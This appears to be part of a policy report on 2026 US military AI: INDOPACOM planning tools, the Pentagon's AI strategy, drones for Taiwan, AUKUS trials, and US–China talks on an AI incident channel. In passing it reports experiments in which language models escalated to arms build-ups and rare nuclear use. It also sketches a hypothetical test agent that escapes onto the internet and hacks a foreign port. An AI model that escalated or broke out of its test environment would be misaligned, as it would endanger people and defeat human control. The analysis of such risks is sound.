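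The best-known planning tool is Thunderforge, which Scale AI is building with Anduril and Microsoft. It combines language models with simulations so that planners can draft several courses of action, test them against a simulated enemy and compare the results. Its intended uses include planning campaigns and allocating resources across a whole region, according to Defense One (2025). The command planned to use it in the second half of Pacific Sentry, a 2025 exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated opponent. Stephenson's account in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) predates the test, so it doesn't show whether the tool improved the plans.

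Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander, listed more tools for Congress in April 2026. Most of them were prototypes.

| System | Purpose | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for headquarters staff | Planning and analysis | In use |
| INDOPACOM Mission Network | Sharing data securely with allies | In use, April 2026 |
| Joint Sustainment Decision Tool | Supply decisions | Prototype, April 2026 |
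| ATOMS and MARS | Managing data on forces and other objects in the region | Prototypes, April 2026 |
| Thunderforge | Drafting and simulating plans | Exercise trial, 2025 |

The Mission Network may matter most to allies. It uses a "zero trust" design, which checks each user and device at every request instead of trusting everyone who has logged in. An Australian officer could see the data that Australia is cleared for without seeing the rest. Paparo (2026), in *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*, told senators that the network had already enabled secure work with several countries.

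The command has also held AI summits with technology companies, the first in 2025. The second, on 23 and 24 February 2026, covered applying AI to military tasks, building networks that survive an attack, and getting good data. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *USINDOPACOM AI Summit Focuses on Practical Integration* (2026) says participants concentrated on partnerships to develop and deploy tools rather than on theory, but it does not name a system that resulted.

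The strongest official claim is that exercises can now run the entire "kill chain", from finding a target to assessing the damage, at every level of command. Andre Stridiron, who manages the command's network of training ranges and simulators across the Pacific, made the claim in August. He said this had never been done before, according to U.S. Pacific Command's *AFCEA Event Highlights Mission-Ready AI and PMTEC's Role in Pacific Warfighting Readiness* (2026). He was speaking about his own programme to an industry audience and gave no figures for speed or accuracy. Exercises are also easier than war because no enemy is destroying the network.

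Officers who run the networks have been more cautious. Brigadier General Michael Smith found 30 major IT gaps that limited the command's ability to modernise, according to GovCIO Media & Research (2025). In AFCEA's *Indo-Pacific Command Takes on Generative AI*, Colonel Alton Johnson answered "So, we're not" when asked how the military was keeping up with generative AI, though he credited the headquarters with making progress.

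The command also lost its main AI supplier in late February 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The staff in Hawaii had relied heavily on the company's Claude models. Stephenson had started planning in September 2025 to make the workforce less dependent on any one model. "Now we're just going faster," he said. The command learned the risk of relying on a single supplier more than three months before the Commerce Department cut allies off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

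### The January 2026 strategy

The dispute with Anthropic was over who decides how the military may use a model. According to The Cipher Brief, the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already taken the opposite position in an AI strategy signed on 9 January and published by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract within 180 days. Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid a use the law allows.

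Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force, and most of his orders are about speed. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and this is now a primary criterion for choosing them. He set up seven "pace-setting projects", with first demonstrations due in six months. One develops drone swarms, and another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Regional commanders had to name an officer responsible for AI, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

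He also changed how the department treats testing. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" as a possible "blocker", along with contracting rules and the security approvals software needs to run on military networks. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any of these requirements not set by statute. The strategy does not abolish testing, but officials who want more time for it must now justify the delay.

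Thirty days is short for testing a model that may advise on military operations. Testers may have more time with the most capable models if developers grant early access under the June 2026 executive order. But the government's tests under that order concern hacking ability and would not show whether a model gives sound advice about moving a carrier group.

In the strategy's most quoted sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, but Hegseth did not define the word and may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. On either reading, he told commanders to accept more errors in return for speed.

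Congress still limits what he can do. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper by Courtney, compares the order with binding rules in the defence act for 2026, which the board cannot waive. According to The Cipher Brief, the same act requires the Pentagon to build a department-wide framework for assessing and buying AI. How much testing remains will therefore depend partly on how demanding that framework is.

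### Drones against an invasion of Taiwan

American planners hope large numbers of cheap uncrewed aircraft and boats could slow a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Paparo told The Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for about a month, to give other forces time to arrive. Others have since used the term, as in the title of Chung's *Taiwan military drones unlikely to hasten US 'hellscape' against mainland Chinese attack*.

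An invader has to control the sea and air long enough to land troops and keep them supplied, while a defender only has to deny that control. Military planners traditionally assume that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength. Paparo said on the Reagan Foundation panel that with drones on both sides the ratio looks more like 20 or even 100 to one, but he did not explain how he got those numbers. His general point that drones favor the defender is plausible for a landing, because troopships are slow, expensive and hard to hide, while a drone boat costs little and carries no crew.

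The first attempt to build such a force fell short. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of cheap uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman trace the initiative to the urgency of deterring China and to the Pentagon's habit of developing prototypes that it never buys in quantity. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the military had apparently fielded only hundreds by August 2025, though the exact number is classified.

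Some of the drones were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make. Others were unfinished or only concepts when officials chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to get software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Responsible Statecraft. This last problem is the most serious for Taiwan's defence because, without such software, a thousand drones need roughly a thousand operators, each with a working radio link that China would try to jam.

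The Pentagon passed Replicator to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. "It's alive," Paparo said in December 2025. Funding has since grown far faster than the number of drones.

| Programme | Target | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Multiple thousands by August 2025 | Apparently hundreds |
| Drone Dominance, for small drones | About 340,000 over two years | First orders, for 30,000, due in March 2026 |
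| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for larger drones and boats | No public number | $54.6 billion requested for 2027, up from $225.9 million in 2026 |
| Taiwan's own programme | 100,000 drones by 2028 | Ministry proposed over 200,000 drones and 1,000 boats in March 2026 |

The 340,000 figure is a poor guide to what the United States could do in the Taiwan Strait. These drones weigh less than 20 pounds (9 kilograms) and cost an average of about $3,000. Most drones of that size could not cross the strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so they would be useful mainly to troops already on Taiwan or nearby islands. Stopping ships at sea requires the larger attack drones and boats that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group handles.

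Its budget request is about 240 times its 2026 funding, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes it as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. Much of that money would not buy drones. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down a nearly identical figure, $53.6 billion, into $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems and the rest for defences against drones, supply, software and staff. In October Hegseth asked Congress for roughly $50 billion through a special budget bill, and it is unclear how far the two requests overlap. Michael said in Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* that without the bill "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast".

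The war with Iran has also drawn away drones that might have gone to the Pacific. The Pentagon said in November that it had sent more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems to its Middle East command in 2026. Over 24,000 were defences against drones, while only about 1,300 were long-range attack drones and about 100 were vessels, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). But the deliveries show that American factories can now produce attack drones in the low thousands, and crews are learning to use them in combat.

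China could build far more drones than the United States. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), Senator Roger Wicker said that Chinese companies have over 90% of the world market for small non-military drones and that American models cost 5 to 25 times as much. Senator Jack Reed added that China also dominates motors and batteries, which American manufacturers must now buy elsewhere. In a long war, China's output could cancel much of the advantage that Paparo expects drones to give the defender.

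Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the purchase and use of drones (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027.

Taiwan has similar trouble acquiring enough drones. *Taiwan's drone program is far too small* (2026), published in The Strategist, criticised the government's plan to spend $1.43 billion on 100,000 drones by 2028 as too small, given how many Ukraine uses. According to the Taiwan Security Monitor, a larger proposal by defence minister Wellington Koo in March would give manufacturers several years of steady orders, letting them build production lines and cut costs. But the opposition controls the legislature, and ChinaTalk calls political support for large purchases of Taiwanese drones "wobbly".

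### AUKUS trials and deliveries

AUKUS is the security pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Under its first pillar, Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines. The second pillar covers advanced technology, including AI, autonomous systems, undersea warfare and hypersonic weapons, and is meant to let each country use the others' systems and data. This matters in the Pacific because the three navies would probably operate far apart.

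Pillar II has produced a long series of trials, which have become more ambitious each year.

| Trial | What the partners did |
|---|---|
| England, April 2023 | Flew and drove AI-equipped vehicles from all three countries as one swarm, which found and tracked military targets |
| United States, February–March 2024 | Flew drones from each country in the same airspace and retrained their AI during the exercise |
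| Australia and United States, October 2024 | Controlled each other's uncrewed systems from opposite sides of the Pacific |
| Australia, July 2025 | Ran shared AI on an Australian patrol aircraft to find submarines |
| Australia, late 2025 | Tested about 30 new systems with over 200 people |
| England, March 2026 | Shared drone data through one command hub in near real time |

The 2023 trial involved more than 70 military and civilian staff, according to Breaking Defense. The 2024 retraining, which Janes described, was a harder test of whether AI could be useful in war. A model that recognises one army's vehicles may miss a new type or a new camouflage pattern. If engineers can collect fresh images, retrain the model and load it onto the drones during the exercise, the enemy gains less from changing how its vehicles look.

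The submarine trial comes closest to a practical military capability. Aircraft drop floating sensors called sonobuoys, which pick up underwater sound, and operators listen for submarines among the noise of ships, waves and whales. The three countries pooled sonobuoy data and wrote algorithms to analyse it. The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms let forces find submarines faster than people could alone, but it gives no figures for the time saved or for false alarms, which could send aircraft to the wrong place.

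Export law slowed the sharing of defence technology during AUKUS's first three years. An American company often needed a State Department licence before sending controlled software or designs to an Australian partner. Since 1 September 2024, an exemption in U.S. arms export rules has let approved organisations in the three countries exchange most defence technology without individual licences. Australia and Britain made matching changes. Some sensitive technologies remain outside the exemption, and small software firms still have to become approved users before they can benefit.

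Deliveries have progressed much less than trials. The partners announced Pillar II's first "signature project" on 30 May 2026, almost five years after the pact. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) said the partners will develop sensors, weapons and other equipment that fit all three countries' uncrewed submarines, with deliveries starting in 2027.

Licensing can explain only part of the delay, since 20 months passed between the exemption and the project. Pillar II has also covered many technologies at once without a large shared budget. After a successful trial, each government must still find money, agree on requirements and sign a contract. Hicks and Sherman describe how often American prototypes fail at that stage, and in AUKUS any of the three governments could fail there. The new project is a sensible, though overdue, start because it is narrower, and equipment that fits existing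 vehicles should be easier to buy than a new vehicle.

Allies outside AUKUS have a small role. Japan joined the 2025 exercise in Australia, where the partners used sound signals to send commands to a large uncrewed submarine. In September 2024, the AUKUS leaders said they were consulting South Korea, Canada and New Zealand about possible work under Pillar II. Japan and South Korea are not AUKUS members and the licence exemption does not cover them, so they take part project by project. Yet Pillar II would need their large shipbuilding and electronics industries for mass production.

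### What is known about the Chinese military

American officials describe China as close behind in military AI. Paparo called its forces a "fast follower" of American advances and objected to letting China buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Washington Times (2026). According to The Cipher Brief, the U.S. intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment calls China the most capable competitor in AI and says China is putting drone swarms into its military doctrine.

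There is better evidence of what the Chinese military wants from AI than of how well its AI works. Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project reported in 2025 that Chinese companies were developing AI for military decisions and combat simulation, and that some had sold products to the armed forces. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies found that DeepSeek had become part of a project to modernise military health care. Purchases show that the military is interested in AI and spending money on it, but a hospital system is little evidence of whether Chinese commanders could use AI to coordinate an invasion.

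Most of these claims also come from American officials and analysts, some of whom want larger budgets or tighter export controls. The threat is still plausible, since China has the engineers, factories and models. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have never seen its AI tools tested in one, whereas the American military has used its own against Iran. The public evidence does not support confident claims that either side leads in military AI.

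### Speed, deterrence and escalation

Paparo argues that faster decisions make war less likely, because Chinese leaders have less reason to attack if American forces can see an attack coming, choose a response and hit the invasion fleet before it lands. The summary of the command's 2026 AI summit predicts that the side that develops, deploys and adapts algorithms fastest will win future wars.

Critics worry that both sides will have less time to think in a crisis. Paparo's statement to Congress that cheap autonomous weapons are "compressing decision timelines" partly supports this concern. If each government fears that the other can disable its forces within minutes, it has a reason to strike first, or to let machines respond before anyone has confirmed an attack.

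AI can lengthen or shorten the time a commander has to respond to an attack. Suppose a missile will arrive in 20 minutes and analysts need 12 to confirm what it is, which leaves the commander eight minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to two minutes, the commander has 18, which makes a mistake less likely. But if the enemy uses AI to prepare its attack in secret and the warning falls to five minutes, the commander has only three, even with the faster analysis. Tools for detecting and understanding an attack are therefore safer than tools for launching one quickly, although the same data and networks can support both.

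*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an experiment that gave language models control of eight fictional countries. In each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from talks to nuclear attack. The experiment tested five models in three scenarios: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

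That experiment is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would use AI, because no commander proposes to let a model run a country, and the models are several generations old. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) is closer to the command's work. It compared the choices 214 national security experts made in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of teams simulated by models. People and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and the way researchers set up the discussion. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

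This is a practical problem for a headquarters that uses models to compare plans. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, staff may get a new model every few months, and each could give more or less aggressive advice than the last without anyone intending it. Testers could catch some of these changes by running each new model through the same set of crises before staff rely on it. This testing takes time, which the January strategy treats as a drawback.

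The command's main safeguard is human control of attacks. Stephenson said Paparo requires "human agency" over offensive weapons but allows defensive ones more autonomy, since a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. He compared the limits on autonomous weapons to a device that stops a torpedo from circling back towards the submarine that fired it. That device guards against a single known fault, but a swarm can fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

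Human approval can also become a formality. Stephenson said American forces in the Middle East were carrying out about 1,000 strikes a day in March 2026, or one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so each has more time per strike, but the pace could be faster in a war over Taiwan. Presidents Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in November that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. An officer who approves targets selected by AI without time to check them would satisfy that wording.

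## U.S.–China talks on AI risk in 2026

The reported Trump–Xi understanding on military AI follows a narrower one that both governments put in writing. Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House said the two leaders had affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary repeated the point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never made such a statement before.

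The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still monitor radar, assess whether missiles were incoming and recommend a launch, and a president who accepted that recommendation would be keeping the promise. Neither government can inspect how the other makes the decision. The two had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but those talks probably did not cover nuclear weapons. The statement is still their firmest agreement on military AI because both governments put it in writing.

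### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the first meeting, in Beijing in May, covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. At the meeting, the presidents created two permanent bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

AI came onto the agenda during preparations for the second meeting. In New York on 20 September, American officials proposed that each government notify the other of serious AI incidents, CNA reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the talks could also cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

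Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then described their AI agreements in almost the same words, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares. They announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. The White House used the term "super intelligence" where China's State Council used "AI", and it promised the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November". Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

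Governments often describe the same meeting differently, so the matching text is good evidence that officials negotiated it line by line. But the text commits both governments to very little. The news site Arab 48 pointed out that the White House did not name the agencies that would run the channel or the kinds of incident that would justify using it.

The presidents also disagreed about what the talks were for. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. At the White House, Xi called for AI development to stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that on 26 September, the day after the summit ended, Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In the same remarks,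 he put the American lead at one to two years, far more than the roughly three months that public tests suggest, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

### Shenzhen in November

The third meeting was on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific economies that China chaired in 2026. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the state news agency account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese government also reported that both sides had promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that Washington had not published its own account by the next day.

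The American account comes from interviews and a press conference. On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he did not describe any. He also told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). In Shenzhen, however, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks are consistent if he expects each country to write its own rules, but it is then unclear how the guardrails would be joint.

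Bessent made the most specific claim on CNBC the same day, but he gave two versions of it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first, broader version would forbid a ship's automatic defences from shooting down a missile unless a sailor approved, a restriction American commanders would be unlikely to accept. The second would let an AI system choose every target once a general had approved the operation.

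VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that none of this appears in any written statement released after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. The presidents probably said something of the kind, since it fits both the Lima statement and Xi's usual phrase. But one side's description of a private conversation does not give officers in either army a rule to follow.

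| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Written | Written | No published procedure or means of checking |
| AI dialogue | Written, September | Written, September | Unclear whether officials have met since |
| AI incident channel | Written, September | Written, September | No published start date or design |
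| AI in general under human control | No matching text | Written, November | A Chinese position |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | A general promise of cooperation on AI | Spoken only; no details |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remarks | No mention of military limits | Spoken only; two versions |

It is unclear whether the dialogue has begun. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the "next exchange" as the Shenzhen summit. If that interpretation is right, the governments have kept their promise, but with only a few minutes of conversation between the presidents rather than a meeting of AI experts.

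The Board of Trade suggests how soon the incident channel might open. The presidents created the board in May, and officials first met, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. At that pace, the channel would open around March 2027. It could take longer, because AI is much harder to discuss than tariffs on toys and farm goods.

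### How an incident channel could work

Military hotlines are the closest model for an AI channel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used text rather than voice so that leaders had time to translate and think. In 1987, they added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange standard notices around the clock, including warnings of missile tests. An AI channel would need to resemble these centers more than the leaders' hotline, because most incidents would be technical and few would need a president's attention.

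The two governments would need to agree in advance on what counts as an incident. A workable definition might cover any AI failure or misuse in one country that has seriously harmed the other, or soon could, especially if the other government might mistake it for an attack. For example, an American lab could be testing an agent's hacking skills when a set-up mistake connects the agent to the internet, and it breaks into a Chinese port's computers. That would clearly qualify, but a chatbot's bad medical advice would not. Bessent's example of a non-state group using AI for a cyberattack would qualify if the group operated in one country and threatened the other.

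The lab would probably know first, so it would have to tell its government quickly. Even the 72 hours that New York's law will allow would be too long, because by then Chinese investigators might have found the intrusion and blamed the U.S. military. Washington would need to require labs to call a duty officer within hours, and Beijing would need the same rule for its own labs.

Open-weight models complicate this step. If a criminal downloads Kimi and uses it in an attack, running it on rented chips in Johor, Moonshot may never find out. The operator of the Malaysian data centre is better placed to notice, but Malaysia is not part of the channel.

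The duty officer would then send a notice with the time of the break-in, the systems affected, the internet addresses the agent was using and whether it was still active. The Chinese side would acknowledge the notice, block those addresses and send back questions. The Americans would withhold the model's weights and details of its training. They would also want to withhold the software flaw the agent had used, since Chinese intelligence could use it against others, but the port's engineers would need to know about the flaw to repair their systems. The governments could agree in advance to share a flaw only once a repair exists, though this would leave the port exposed for longer.

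Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the notice. A spy agency that had been caught in the port's network could send exactly the same message and blame a runaway agent. Suppose Chinese officials start with a probability *p* that the break-in was an accident. They think Washington would send such a notice with probability *a* after a real accident, and with probability *d* to cover up a deliberate attack. After they receive it, the probability of an accident is:

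P(accident | notice) = *ap* / (*ap* + *d*(1 − *p*))

If *p* is 50%, *a* is 80% and *d* is 60%, the notice raises the probability only to 57%. To be persuasive, it must contain something a spy would hate to give away, such as the addresses and access codes that keep the intruder inside the network. If that lowers *d* to 10%, the probability rises to 89%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a vague notice would be nearly useless and a convincing one must give up something the sender values.

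Missile launch notices are easier to trust than notices about AI agents because satellites and radar can confirm a launch within minutes, while an AI agent's break-in may look just like a human hacker's. The United States also has reason to be wary when it sends a notice, since China could reply in order to learn more about the model, or publish the notice to embarrass Washington.

A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to treat military contact as a favour it can withdraw, and it might treat the AI channel the same way after the next American chip rule. In September, the Chinese foreign ministry said the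 two sides would sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which could help if it requires officers to answer calls. Regular test messages would also help, because they would show before a crisis whether one side had stopped responding.

### What APEC agreed

APEC works by consensus and cannot bind its members. In 2025, its leaders met in South Korea and adopted an AI Initiative for 2026–2030 (APEC, 2025). Its digital ministers met in Chengdu, China, on 23 July 2026 and backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance". All 21 economies, including the United States, joined the statement, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). A separate forum the next day called for secure development, responsible adoption, innovation and broad cooperation (APEC, 2026).

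The Chengdu wording gave both China and the United States what they wanted. China could present it as support for the free models its companies publish. American officials could point to the words about security, which let them treat any Chinese model as unsafe. The American export programme already excludes Chinese models.

The leaders' text from Shenzhen has less substance. According to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), the leaders praised APEC's existing work on AI and listed malicious use of AI among the risks their economies should address. Taiwan's delegation said in UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026) that some members had argued over terms such as "AI" and "SI" until the night before, but it warned against seeing the talks simply as a quarrel between Washington and Beijing. China, as host, called the text an "Outlook"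 instead of the usual declaration.

The United States endorsed the APEC text, since members adopted it by consensus. The endorsement is weak evidence of American policy, because Trump attacked "globalist regulation" at the same summit where Xi asked for coordinated governance of AI. Singh (2026) concludes in *Shenzhen APEC* that the agreed wording hid the disagreement without settling it. The text does not commit either government to any action on frontier models.

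### The governments outside the bilateral deal

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, asked for regional cooperation on safe AI when he addressed business leaders in Shenzhen, according to ABC Color's *Los empresarios de la APEC piden reformar el comercio mundial* (2026). He did not pass judgement on the talks between Trump and Xi, but regional cooperation would give Australia a voice that it does not have in those talks.

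Taiwan has the most to fear from a private bargain between the United States and China. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* reported that in May Trump called a large arms sale to the island a "negotiating chip" with China, causing concern in Taiwan. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi raised Taiwan and AI in the same conversation, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. There is no evidence that Trump conceded anything on Taiwan in exchange for an AI agreement.

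A strict rule on military AI could still weaken Taiwan's defence. American plans to stop an invasion rely on drones, whose radio links China would try to jam. A drone that can attack autonomously remains useful after losing its link, but not if the rule makes it wait for a human decision. China's own drones would face the same rule, but an invading fleet could also use crewed ships and aircraft. Taipei therefore has reason to prefer Bessent's narrow version.

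Japan would gain from any arrangement that stopped an AI accident from turning into a war nearby. It would gain more if Washington passed on the warnings it received, especially after the autumn's cyberattacks, but the September text does not provide for this. Japan has little chance of setting up a similar channel with China for now because relations between the two are poor. Singh describes a visibly strained reception for Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi in Shenzhen.

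Southeast Asian governments have no common position even on the two powers' coalitions. Kyle Chan told CNA that both initiatives needed more input from Asia and the Global South. That criticism applies more strongly to the U.S.–China talks, which no other country can join. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun partly addressed this concern when he called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the UN should have a central role. A central UN role is attractive to governments outside the talks, but Washington rejects global governance of AI. Vietnam will chair APEC in 2027 and could put AI incidents that cross several borders on the agenda.

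### Whether rivals can agree on AI safety

Sceptics can point to the week of the Shenzhen summit. Three days before it, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump said after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this will not slow its labs, and it will suspect that any Chinese safety proposal is meant to slow them. Anthropic has argued that a larger American lead would make safety talks easier, but it would also give the United States less reason to make concessions.

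An agreement would also be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but nobody can tell from outside a drone whether its software waits for a human decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He expects commanders under pressure to defer to machines unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make. Each military would have to give up some speed and trust the other to do the same.

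The case for narrow agreements rests on dangers that both governments want to avoid. Alvin Graylin of Stanford University told CNA that neither would like to see the most powerful capabilities in the hands of "rogue actors". Bessent said that keeping a human in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". The Cold War offers a precedent, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline within a year of nearly going to war, while they kept building missiles.

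The shared-risk argument fits events so far better than the rivalry argument does, but mainly because the two governments have chosen subjects that require almost no concessions. Neither has agreed to delay a model, open a lab to inspectors or give up a weapon. The rivalry argument explains that limit well, but not why two rivals should fail to exchange warnings about a criminal group or a runaway agent. Such warnings help both sides and reveal little if the governments design them carefully.

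Liao also says that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials could work through such scenarios in the dialogue without revealing anything about their models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least name the two offices that will answer the incident channel.
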